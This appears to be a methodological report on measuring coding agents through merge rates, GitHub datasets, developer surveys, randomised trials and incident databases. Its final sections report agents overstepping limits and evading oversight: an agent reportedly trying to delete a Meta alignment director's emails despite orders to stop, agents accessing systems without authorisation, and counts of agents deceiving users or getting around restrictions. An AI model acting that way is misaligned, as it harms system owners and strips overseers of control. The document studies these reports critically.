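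The merge rate may cover only Cognition's own code. @IT introduced the figures as internal company data and placed the merge rate between two figures about Cognition's own software. One is the share of commits (saved sets of code changes) that Devin generated, which rose from 13% to 89%. Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026) confirms that the 89% refers to code committed by Cognition's own engineers. The other is the number of pull requests merged inside the company, which grew 18.2-fold between November 2025 and August 2026. However, the same @IT passage also gives the growth in weekly Devin sessions, which probably includes customers' sessions, so the merge rate may include customers' code too.

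The dates could also explain the conflict. Several of the interview's figures end in May 2026. If the merge rate does too, "a year earlier" means May 2025, and 40% could fall between the 34% and the 67%. Cognition hasn't published enough to show which explanation is right. Both claims suggest that people accept more of Devin's work than they used to, but they can't be combined to calculate a rate of improvement.

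### How a merge rate can fall while the agent improves

A change in the mix of tasks can outweigh a change in the agent. In this invented example, customers trust an agent more in year 2 and give it harder work:

| | Share of work, year 1 | Merge rate, year 1 | Share of work, year 2 | Merge rate, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80% | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Hard tasks | 20% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
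| All tasks | 100% | 42% | 100% | 39% |

The agent got better at both kinds of task, but its total merge rate fell from 42% (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%) to 39% (0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25%). This is an example of Simpson's paradox.

The usual remedy is to hold the mix of tasks constant. With year 1's mix, the year 2 agent would have a merge rate of 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 25%, or 53%. So the agent's improvement raised the rate by 11 points, and the harder work lowered it by 14. With year 2's mix, the year 1 agent would have had a merge rate of only 26%, which makes the improvement 13 points. The improvement is larger with year 2's mix because the agent improved more on hard tasks, which are a larger share of that mix. A publisher could use either mix, provided it used the same one every year and reported the merge rate for each type of task.

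### Agents' pull requests on public GitHub

Outsiders can examine agents' work on GitHub, a website where many software projects keep their code. Researchers most often use the AIDev dataset. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) introduced it with 456,535 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a later version has 932,791. AIDev identifies agents by their bot accounts, labels and the metadata of code changes.

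Many studies use a subset of 33,596 pull requests from projects with at least 100 GitHub stars, which are similar to bookmarks. Codex made 65% of these pull requests, so an average over the whole subset mostly describes Codex.

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, studied 7,156 of the pull requests, all reviewed or commented on by someone other than their creator. Only Devin improved consistently. Its merge rate rose by 0.77 percentage points a week over 32 weeks, from about 60% to 80%, though a straight-line trend accounts for only about a third of the variation in the weekly figures. The other agents' rates stayed roughly level, but their records covered only 11 to 19 weeks.

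Projects accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation and 66.1% of their new features. New features' share of Devin's work grew by 9.8 percentage points, so Pinna and colleagues suggest that its rising merge rate may understate its improvement. Any such effect was probably small. If the extra features had replaced only documentation, the 16-point gap in acceptance rates would have lowered Devin's merge rate by about 1.6 points (0.098 × 16). If they had replaced bug fixes, the new mix might have been easier for Devin, because projects accepted only 45.6% of its fixes.

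The choice of projects makes a much larger difference. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) looked only at Python projects and found that they had merged 512 of Devin's 1,355 closed pull requests. *Devin*, a page from Amplifying, a research group that tracks coding agents, covers all of public GitHub, including small personal projects.

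| Source | Period | Pull requests counted | Devin's merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognition | Published November 2025 | Not stated | 67% |
| Pinna and colleagues | December 2024 to July 2025 | Closed, at least 100 stars, with outside feedback | 61.6% |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues | November 2024 to November 2025 | Closed, at least 100 stars, Python only | 37.8% |
| Amplifying | June to August 2026 | All public projects | 60.3% |
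| Amplifying | August to October 2026 | All public projects | 70.4% |

The two academic studies differ by 24 points for the same agent over overlapping periods, which is more than Devin's total improvement in Pinna and colleagues' data. Amplifying's figure for Devin rose by ten points in two months, but Devin's users also changed. As of August, 1,756 people had opened the latest 12,600 or so pull requests, compared with 1,220 as of October. This smaller group used Devin more heavily, and its habits could have changed the merge rate even if the agent stayed the same.

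Comparisons between agents are even less reliable. GitHub Copilot's merge rate is 45% in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) and 68% in Pinna and colleagues' study, though both cover open-source projects. LogicStar points out that Copilot opens draft pull requests without asking, while Codex opens one only after its user has approved the work. Codex's merge rate therefore excludes work its users rejected in private. LogicStar advises great caution in using merge rates to judge an agent's quality.

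Public records contain failures that an automatic test would never show. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which researchers sorted rejected pull requests by hand. Most were rejected because reviewers abandoned them, they duplicated other work, or their builds or tests failed. A test would pass a correct fix for a bug that somebody else had already fixed. But not every rejection reflects on the code, since a pull request may be abandoned only because the maintainer was busy.

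Records can also show what happens after a merge. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged pull requests from agents with 2,275 from people, and found that the agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely. The comparison covers only code that the projects had accepted, so it isn't evidence about everything the agents wrote.

The same study found that merge rates stayed fairly stable over time. However, it measured time by dividing the period between an agent's first and last pull request in each project into quarters, so a quarter could be two days in one project and two months in another. Stability on that scale doesn't rule out that newer models are better than older ones.

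### What a merge shows

A merge is evidence of quality only if someone might have refused it. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) found that this is often not the case. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Claude Fable 5, a US export control directive cut off access to the model for 19 days. Most of its users switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro. Hua followed 297 of them through the suspension and compared them with a control group of 8,908 developers who never used Fable 5.

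This design avoids a common problem in records of use: people may save their hardest tasks for the strongest model. Here the same people lost and regained access to Fable 5 for reasons unrelated to their work. Access raised the share of pull requests merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). Hua also compared developers' work in the weeks before and after five other upgrades, and the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to +0.2). Neither change was statistically significant.

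The paper's title claims more than its results support. Developers who upgraded were already getting 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week, so even a perfect model could have added only 5.5 points. The number of pull requests merged per week has no such ceiling. Relative to developers who didn't switch models, those who upgraded got 2.4% more merged, but the interval runs from −4.9% to +10.2%, which includes gains that a company would value. Neither measure shows whether developers took on more difficult work. After access returned, only 26.9% of the former users' pull requests named Fable 5, which weakened the comparison.

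In a sample of 2,019 of these pull requests, authors merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from any other account. METR's maintainers rejected much of the agent-written code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers were judging strangers' contributions to established projects, whereas most of Hua's developers were accepting work they had asked an agent to do.

Amplifying's *Methodology* states that its merge rates include cases where developers merged their own work. This could explain much of the spread in merge rates on Amplifying's *Coding Agents* page, which lists Claude Code at 91.5%, Codex at 87.1%, Devin at 61.3% and Google's Jules at 43.3%. Between August and October 2026, 86.9% of Devin's merged pull requests had no review record. In projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, a person other than the author had reviewed about half.

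If review becomes less common, a rising merge rate may partly reflect lower standards. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 open projects from AI developers and other organisations working on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that share hardly changed after early 2024. The share for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight points lower. This gap disappears when contributors are weighted, so it seems to come from certain heavy users rather than a general reluctance to review AI's code. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% to under 30%.

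### Output inside one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses private records that public datasets lack. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average number of pull requests opened per active developer each month rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

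AI tools probably caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. The average effect over the whole period was 42% in their basic model, but 14% or 18% under two methods that compare adopters only with people who haven't yet adopted. Neither of the lower estimates was statistically significant at the usual level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use.

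The effect appeared to grow, from 1.51 times after three months with the tools to 1.99 times after nine. But three new models came out during the study, and the researchers couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice. When they tested for a jump in August 2025, a month with no release, they found one as large as those at the actual releases. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

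A public target gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, but the researchers found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. These results make it unlikely that developers simply gamed the target, but they don't measure how useful the extra code was.

Merge and revert rates changed little, but the review process changed considerably. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with written comments from human reviewers fell from 39% to about 21%. The share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The revert rate is therefore better evidence than the merge rate that quality didn't fall sharply,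 but it would miss code that works and is hard to maintain.

No test of a coding agent would have shown the extra work for reviewers. The company's pull requests more than tripled while its number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Tests built from small, separate tasks might also miss differences between older and newer projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, so age may not explain the difference.

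He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit what developers could spend on it.

### From more code to more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, traced the effect from writing code to releasing software. They combined GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on their use of AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. As a check, they applied the same method to coding tools without AI.

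Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised the number of commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. Output grew much less at later stages of the work. With all three kinds of tool, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

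Demirer and colleagues attribute this to bottlenecks in the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. A simplified version of their model, with equal weight on both inputs, is:

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here Y is finished output, X is the code that AI helps produce and H is human effort at the next stage. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If all three start at 1 and H stays there, doubling X raises Y by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise Y by only 26%, because the fixed amount of human effort limits output.

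Besides the bottleneck, another possible explanation for the pattern is that AI tools write longer code for the same job. If so, the amount of work grew by less than the 17-fold increase in lines. The gap between pull requests and releases is harder to explain this way.

The researchers also checked four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months hadn't risen in any of the four. The new apps may be worse, or people may need more time to find them. Neither source of data covers software that companies build for their own use, which is much of what Cognition's customers use Devin for. Even so, the results make it risky to treat an increase in code as an equal increase in useful software.

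### Attribution and incentives

Researchers studying GitHub have to infer which agent did the work and how many attempts it made, both of which a tester would know. Amplifying found no public trace of 12 of the 34 agents it tracked, because their work appears under the developer's name. It cannot see private projects, and one common way of merging code removes an agent's signature. For agents that sign their work, Amplifying's largest counts can vary by 30% to 40% between measurements.

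A change in these traces can look like a change in use. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026), the December edition of a periodic report, counts nine pull requests from Jules and 170 from Copilot's agent in the latest week. Each agent had made more than 10,000 a week a year earlier, and both counts had fallen by about 99% or more within four weeks. A fault in the traces seems more likely than two products losing nearly all their users in the same month.

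The edition's text seems to consist of older sentences with updated numbers, and it still describes Jules as rising and the decline of Copilot's agent as real. But it also explains that Codex once seemed to disappear because an earlier signal had stopped working, so a reader who looked only at the latest figures could report a collapse that hadn't happened.

Another problem is that people who report on agents in use often benefit from the result. A company can choose whichever rate makes its product look best, and a manager with a target can count pull requests without asking what they achieved. According to @IT, Cognition has promised to pay customers the difference, up to $10 million, if Devin produces less value than they paid for. Cognition therefore has a financial reason to prefer generous measures of Devin's value, though customers also have a reason to check them.

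Cognition could remove much of the uncertainty by sending a random 1% of tasks to last year's version of Devin. Devin already sends demanding tasks to the strongest models and routine ones to cheaper models. Cognition could then compare the old and new versions on the same mix of work from the same customers. The differences in how often customers merged the code and how often they later reverted it would show how much Devin had improved at the work customers give it.

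## Surveys of developers and companies

Surveys can include developers whom records of agents' pull requests miss, such as those who don't use agents and those whose agents' work appears under their own names. They also collect opinions, which aren't in the logs. Stack Overflow has surveyed developers every year since 2011 and has asked about AI tools since 2023, which makes its series one of the longest on the subject.

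### Use and trust in Stack Overflow's survey

From 2023 to 2025, Stack Overflow asked developers, "Do you currently use AI tools in your development process?" It also asked how much they trusted the accuracy of the tools' output. The figures below come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), its *2024 Developer Survey* and the 2025 edition, except the figure for use in 2026, which comes from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*.

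| Edition | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust it | Who answered the question on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | not stated | People who used AI tools or planned to |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 30% | Probably users only |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | Users and non-users |
| 2026 | 83% | no comparable figure | no comparable figure | Different questions |

Between 2024 and 2025, use rose by 17 points while trust fell by ten. The company's press release, *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), made this fall its headline, although the series was only three editions old. Some news reports gave different figures for the same survey. TechSpot's *Developers increasingly embrace AI tools*, for example, reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%. The 29% figure is close to the share who answered "somewhat trust" and seems to leave out those who answered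 "highly trust".

The real fall in trust was probably smaller, because Stack Overflow appears to have changed whom it asked. In 2024, about 37,600 respondents used AI tools and 37,302 answered the question on trust, so Stack Overflow seems to have asked only users. In 2025, about 26,400 respondents used AI tools, but 33,244 answered. Nearly 7,000 of those answers must have come from people who didn't use the tools, and many of them may avoid AI because they distrust it.

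The published counts limit how large this effect could be. About 10,900 respondents said they trusted the tools in 2025. If all of them were users, 41% of users trusted the tools, two points less than in 2024. If non-users were as trusting as users, trust among users fell by the full ten points. The actual drop was probably somewhere in between.

Including non-users seems to have made a large difference to the 2025 results. On a related question, the share of respondents with a "very unfavorable" view of AI tools rose from 1.2% in 2024 to 9.6% in 2025. Judging by the number of responses, Stack Overflow appears to have asked that question in 2024 only of people who used the tools or planned to. Stack Overflow publishes each respondent's answers without names, so anyone could recalculate the 2025 figures for users alone.

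Stack Overflow also misreports one of its results. The 2025 edition states that the share of professional developers who thought AI tools struggled with complex tasks fell from 35% to 29%. Those percentages match the shares who thought the tools handled complex tasks well. The share who rated them bad or very poor fell from 45% to 41%. That fall may be due to a new option in the 2025 question for people who didn't know or didn't use AI for such tasks. Among those who gave an opinion, 34% were positive in both years, and the negative share rose from 45% to 49%.

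### What changed in 2026

In 2026 Stack Overflow reworded its question on use to cover agents as well as AI tools, and to ask about people's jobs rather than their "development process". Respondents could select more than one type of tool. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) lists this change and one other. Stack Overflow no longer asks whether someone is a developer by profession, so Our World in Data now counts people who create code as a primary part of their job. Figures from before and after these changes are not directly comparable, and the rise in the share using AI tools from 79% to 83% could come from the new wording alone.

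The 2026 figures on trust also come from new questions. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) reports that almost half of respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its work, but only 6.6% trust it with important decisions. @IT's *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026) reports that use is close to saturation and that the results are more nuanced than the earlier pattern of rising use and falling trust. So the 2026 figures don't show whether trust is still falling. They do suggest that the old question was too general, since a developer may trust an agent to write a small script but not to choose a database.

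The sample has also shrunk, from about 65,000 responses in 2024 to 49,009 in 2025, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), and then to 30,903 in 2026. Only 17,464 people answered the 2026 question on use. That is enough for a small margin of error, but respondents choose to take part, and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its website, blog and email list. Developers who now ask an AI model instead of visiting the site are less likely to see the survey, which could make its figures for AI use too low.

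The evidence of growth is stronger for agents. In the 2025 survey, 14% of respondents used agents at work daily and another 17% used them less often. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) compares this with a smaller "pulse" survey from April 2026, in which 37% used them daily. The two surveys may have reached different groups of people, but a different mix of jobs could hardly explain a rise of 23 points. Daily use in the 2026 survey ranged from 28% among academic researchers to 52% among software architects, so the mix could shift the total by several points, but even the lowest group was at twice the 2025 average.

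The US Census Bureau's survey of companies shows how much a question's wording can affect the results. In late 2025, about 10% of firms reported using AI under the old wording. Under a broader wording, about 18% did in November 2025 and 22% did by July 2026. Reported use rose only four points under the broader wording, but combining the two series would make it appear to have more than doubled in under a year. The broader wording gave a figure roughly 1.8 times as high in late 2025. If that ratio still held in July, the old wording would have given about 12%.

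### Google's DORA survey

DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied software teams for more than a decade. Its *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) combines survey responses from nearly 5,000 technology professionals with over 100 hours of qualitative data. The report describes AI as an amplifier that magnifies the strengths of well-run organisations and the problems of struggling ones.

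In DORA's 2025 survey, 90% of respondents used AI. DORA's published questions include "Do you currently use AI tools as part of your work?", which allows only yes or no. Someone who occasionally consults a chatbot and someone who leaves agents running all day would both answer yes. The questions about how often people use AI and how much they rely on it are more useful for tracking agents.

TechTarget (2025) puts the previous year's figure at 76%. In *How are developers using AI?* (2025), Google's Ryan Salva calls the change a 14% increase, but it is a rise of 14 percentage points, or 18%. DORA has also changed how it asks about AI. For an earlier report on generative AI, it asked people to estimate what percentage of their team's work AI supported. Anyone comparing DORA's figures across years would need to check which question produced each one.

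DORA's 2025 results also show high use and low trust. Digital Watch's *AI transforms software development according to DORA 2025 report* puts use at 90% and trust at 24%, and calls the contrast a "trust paradox". These figures cover only one year, so they don't show that trust is falling as use rises. According to DORA (2025), the barriers to trust include loss of skills, loss of jobs and malicious use as well as wrong code. Trust could therefore fall even if agents made fewer mistakes.

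Survey results also differ on code quality. In DORA's survey, 59% said that AI improved the quality of code. In Stack Overflow's survey from the same year, about 38% agreed that agents had improved the quality of their own code and 30% disagreed. The results need not match, because DORA asked about AI in general, Stack Overflow asked about agents, and the samples differ.

Using the wrong denominator can cause similar confusion. The 2026 edition of a yearly survey by JetBrains, which sells programming tools, had 28,945 respondents. @IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026) reports that over half of employed developers use agents for at least 60% of their tasks. IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) limits this finding to employed developers who already use coding agents. If 60% of employed developers used coding agents, the second version would mean that more than 30% of employed developers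 used them this heavily.

### A trends report without a trend

Anthropic's *2026 Agentic Coding Trends Report* (2026) mostly contains predictions and customer stories. It lists eight trends that Anthropic expects to define coding with agents that year, such as agents working in teams and people outside engineering writing software. Anthropic says these predictions reflect what it sees among its customers and are not certain.

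The customer stories are all successes. At Rakuten, engineers gave Claude Code a task in a software library of 12.5 million lines, and it finished after working on its own for seven hours. A customer of Augment Code took two weeks to finish a project that its chief technology officer had expected to take four to eight months. These stories show what was possible at least once, but not how many similar projects failed or whether the chief technology officer's estimate was realistic.

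Some of the predictions are specific enough to check, such as agents working for days at a time. Others have no threshold for success. For example, a generous reader could conclude that agents have learned when to ask for help after one agent asks a useful question.

The report's broadest figures are that developers use AI in roughly 60% of their work but can "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their tasks. The foreword attributes these figures to "developers" and links to a study by Anthropic's Societal Impacts team, *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. According to a later passage, they come from Anthropic's internal research on its own engineers. Because Anthropic makes Claude, its engineers have unusually good access to it and are probably unusually skilled with it, so the figures may not apply elsewhere.

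The distinction between use and delegation is still valuable, because a survey of use alone would count an engineer who checks every line the same as one who checks nothing. If Anthropic asked its engineers the same two questions every year and published the answers with the number of respondents, the results would show a trend, although only for one company. Its 21 January 2026 blog post announcing the report repeats the two figures without mentioning that the developers were Anthropic's own.

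### Feeling faster and being faster

Over 80% of respondents in DORA's 2025 survey reported that AI had made them more productive, and 69% in Stack Overflow's survey agreed that agents had made them more productive. METR's randomised trial from early 2025 gives a reason to doubt such answers. According to Libnanews, METR studied 16 experienced developers completing 246 tasks in large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI.

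The developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Yet after the experiment they still believed that AI had made them faster, even though the work was fresh in their memory. Someone who answers a yearly survey has to remember much more work and has no comparison group.

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The participants mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with Claude models from early 2025, and they knew their projects so well that an assistant could add little to their knowledge. Other trials from that period found gains. A paper from February 2025 combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, and estimated that those who used GitHub Copilot completed 26% more tasks a week. The 19% and 26% results can't be averaged because the studies differ in their tools, developers and outcome measures.

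METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, but announced on 24 February 2026 that the results were unreliable and that it would change the design. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and others kept certain tasks out of the experiment. Some ran several agents at once, which made it hard to record how long each task took. The new estimates suggested a speed-up, but their margins of error included zero. METR's researchers think it plausible that AI helps developers more than it did in early 2025, but these data can't show by how much.

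The missing tasks can make the measured saving too small. Suppose AI halves the time for 50 of a developer's 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds 40 of the tasks that AI speeds up, only 10 of the remaining 60 benefit, and the measured saving is about 8%. The bias grows as people come to depend on AI, so repeating the old design every year could have produced a flat trend while the tools improved.

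### Why surveys can't give a failure rate

Stack Overflow asked in its 2025 survey which problems people had encountered with AI tools. The most common, at 66%, was a solution that was "almost right, but not quite", followed by extra time spent debugging AI-generated code, at 45%. Only 4% had encountered no problems. These figures are shares of people, so they don't measure how often AI tools fail.

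A share of this kind can rise while the tools improve. If each task has a chance p of going wrong in a particular way, and a developer gives the tool n independent tasks, the chance of encountering the problem at least once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool fails on 1% of tasks, a developer who gives it 20 tasks has an 18% chance of at least one failure. If the failure rate halves to 0.5% and the developer gives the tool 200 tasks, the chance rises to 63%. A survey would therefore show more than three times as many people having trouble with a tool that fails half as often. Stack Overflow's answer also covers any problem the developer noticed, from a misnamed variable to a security hole.

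In JetBrains' 2026 survey, as reported by IT之家, 58% of developers said they spend more time reviewing what AI produces, and 42% said they spend more time correcting or rewriting it. This suggests that work has shifted toward review and correction, which fits the growing burden on reviewers in the company that He and colleagues studied. But the extra correction could come from worse code or from more of it.

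DORA gets a little closer to measuring failure because it asks about the stability of software releases. TechTarget reports that in 2025 AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery but was still associated with less stable releases. This is a correlation between teams' survey answers, and releases can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

Surveys are therefore good for tracking adoption, trust and the problems that people notice, as long as the questions and respondents stay the same. Calculating a failure rate also requires the number of attempts and a reliable judgement of each one, and developers don't normally record either. A survey could ask developers how many of their last ten agent tasks they had to redo, which would at least supply the number of attempts, but METR's trial is a reason to check a sample of those answers against the agents' logs.

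## Counts of incidents and failure reports required by law

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused it, or acted outside its permissions. The public learns of incidents from journalists and users, from developers that disclose their own, or from authorities that receive legally required reports. So far, nearly all published counts depend on journalists and users.

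### Databases built from news reports

Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, describes the AI Incident Database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports. Human editors check each submission against a threshold of AI involvement. Stanford HAI, which uses the database as its main source on incidents, reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The yearly total was below 100 until 2022. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that these totals can still change because editors keep adding older events.

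Most incidents in the database do not involve agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 into ten groups. The largest was scams and impersonation, with 27. Only 11 (7%) were in the group for agentic systems, cybersecurity and operational misuse.

Even those 11 aren't a count of agent incidents, because they include scammers' alleged use of Google's Gemini to build phishing sites and leave out robotaxis, which act with little supervision but are in another group. At least three of the 11 happened before May. In one of those three, in February, an agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of an alignment director at Meta despite her commands to stop.

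The database numbers its incidents in order, so the quarterly roundups show how many it added:

| Period | Incidents added |
|---|---|
| August–October 2025 | 101 |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 108 |
| February–April 2026 | 109 |
| May–July 2026 | 148 |

The number of recorded incidents rose 36% in the last quarter. At least 15 of the new incidents, more than a third of the increase, come from Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of fake videos around the election and then searched back through the local press. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs, since they partly reflect what the editors researched.

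The OECD's monitor is automated and much larger. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then classify each event about AI. An incident is an event that has led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of rights, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database has for all of 2025.

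Hazards are a much looser category than incidents. In September 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, including a study that warned of overreliance on chatbots and a speech by China's minister of state security. When the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called on 12 September for slower AI development, the monitor recorded the news coverage as two hazards. Anyone using the data to study failures would need to exclude hazards.

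The monitor also adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. A widely covered incident can therefore raise the count more than an obscure one. The classification method changed in November 2024, so counts from before and after the change are not directly comparable until the OECD finishes reclassifying the older events.

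Other publications reuse these collections. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that classifies the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts its monitor's data into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall even while its number of incidents rises.

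### Counting reports of disobedient agents

The Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, comes closest to an incident count specific to agents. It searches the social network X for posts in which people share evidence that an AI system ignored instructions, deceived them or got around a restriction. Incident databases built from news reports tend to miss such cases because they involve no deaths and the details are technical.

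In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) counted 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They collected over 183,420 posts, all with a screenshot or a link to a shared conversation, and scored the reports out of nine for evidence of scheming or related behaviour. They define scheming as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the developer or user. An incident needed at least five points, and several reports of the same event counted once. Behaviour that is misaligned but not covert can meet this threshold, so most readers would probably not call every case scheming. The count also includes incidents involving chatbots.

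The Observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and a total of 1,664 for 2026, according to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026). If that total covered only January to July, the first five months would have averaged 240 incidents each, well above June's figure. But *Число сообщений о «взбесившихся ИИ-агентах» почти удвоилось за месяц* (2026), on the Russian site ixbt.com, reports that the latest two months had the highest frequency so far. The total may include most of August, since the Observatory published its report on the 28th. Without the full monthly series, dividing 1,664 by seven does not give a reliable monthly average.

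The OECD's monitor then listed news of the July figure, itself a count from another database, as an entry titled *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026).

### From a count to a rate

The number of incidents in a database is roughly:

count = N × r × d

Here N is the number of tasks that agents run, r is the average number of incidents per task, and d is the share of incidents that reach the database. Only r measures how agents behave, but doubling any one of them doubles the count.

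The Observatory's July figure was 1.94 times June's. If people used agents 20% more and posted 60% more of the incidents they saw, the count would be 1.92 times as high with no change in r. Willingness to post could have risen sharply in a month, though use probably didn't double. In mid-July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed an attack that OpenAI later traced to its own agents, and people who had just read about it may have been more inclined to post screenshots of incidents. The posts come only from X, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose partly because many people there deploy AI at work or are interested in its safety, so the data are less informative about agents that other people use.

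Shaffer Shane and colleagues tried to account for attention. Between the first and last months of their data, incidents rose 4.9-fold while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold. Dividing the first figure by the second leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold that extra discussion doesn't explain, but extra use could. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers who used agents daily rose about 2.6-fold between 2025 and April 2026, and each user may also have given agents more work. The periods and samples differ, so this doesn't prove that r stayed flat, but with use growing this much, it's hard to infer a large rise in r from the count.

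The OECD's monitor also shows incidents as a share of all AI news, and that share has fallen. This measure adjusts for how much the press writes about AI but not for how much people use it. A month of heavy coverage of AI companies' stock prices would lower the figure even if agents caused more harm.

A survey has a clearer denominator than a count of incidents. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. This suggests that incidents became more frequent at affected organisations, but the survey doesn't show how much more those organisations were using AI.

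Calculating an incident rate requires the number of tasks run or the hours agents worked, and the choice affects the trend. Suppose one agent causes one incident per 1,000 five-minute tasks and another causes one per 1,000 five-hour tasks. Their rates per task are equal, but per 1,000 hours the first causes 12 incidents and the second 0.2. As agents take on longer work, incidents per task could rise while incidents per hour fall. Hours seem the better measure for unattended agents, since each extra hour is another chance to do damage. Rates should also be reported separately for agents with different permissions, because an agent that can only read files can't delete them.

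Developers have most of these data in their logs. Publishing even a rounded number of agent hours each quarter alongside the incidents would be more useful than creating another database of news stories.

### Delays before disclosure

In the summer of 2026, several agents acted against real computer systems without authorisation. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology, attributes the reports of these incidents to Hugging Face and OpenAI, Anthropic, and the UK AI Security Institute. All have the skills to investigate an agent and a reason to publish. A small company whose agent did something similar might never find out, or might fix the damage and tell nobody.

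The delays varied widely. Hugging Face disclosed the attack of 11–13 July on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents were probably responsible. Another OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government portal in June. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it to the government in September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed events that dated back to April, so the earliest were missing from public counts for at least three months.

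Such delays make the counts for the latest months too low in any incident series. If incidents take three months to emerge, a chart that ends today will omit many from the current quarter. If companies start disclosing faster, counts for recent months will be more complete, and therefore higher than the counts available at the same point a year earlier, even if agents have not changed.

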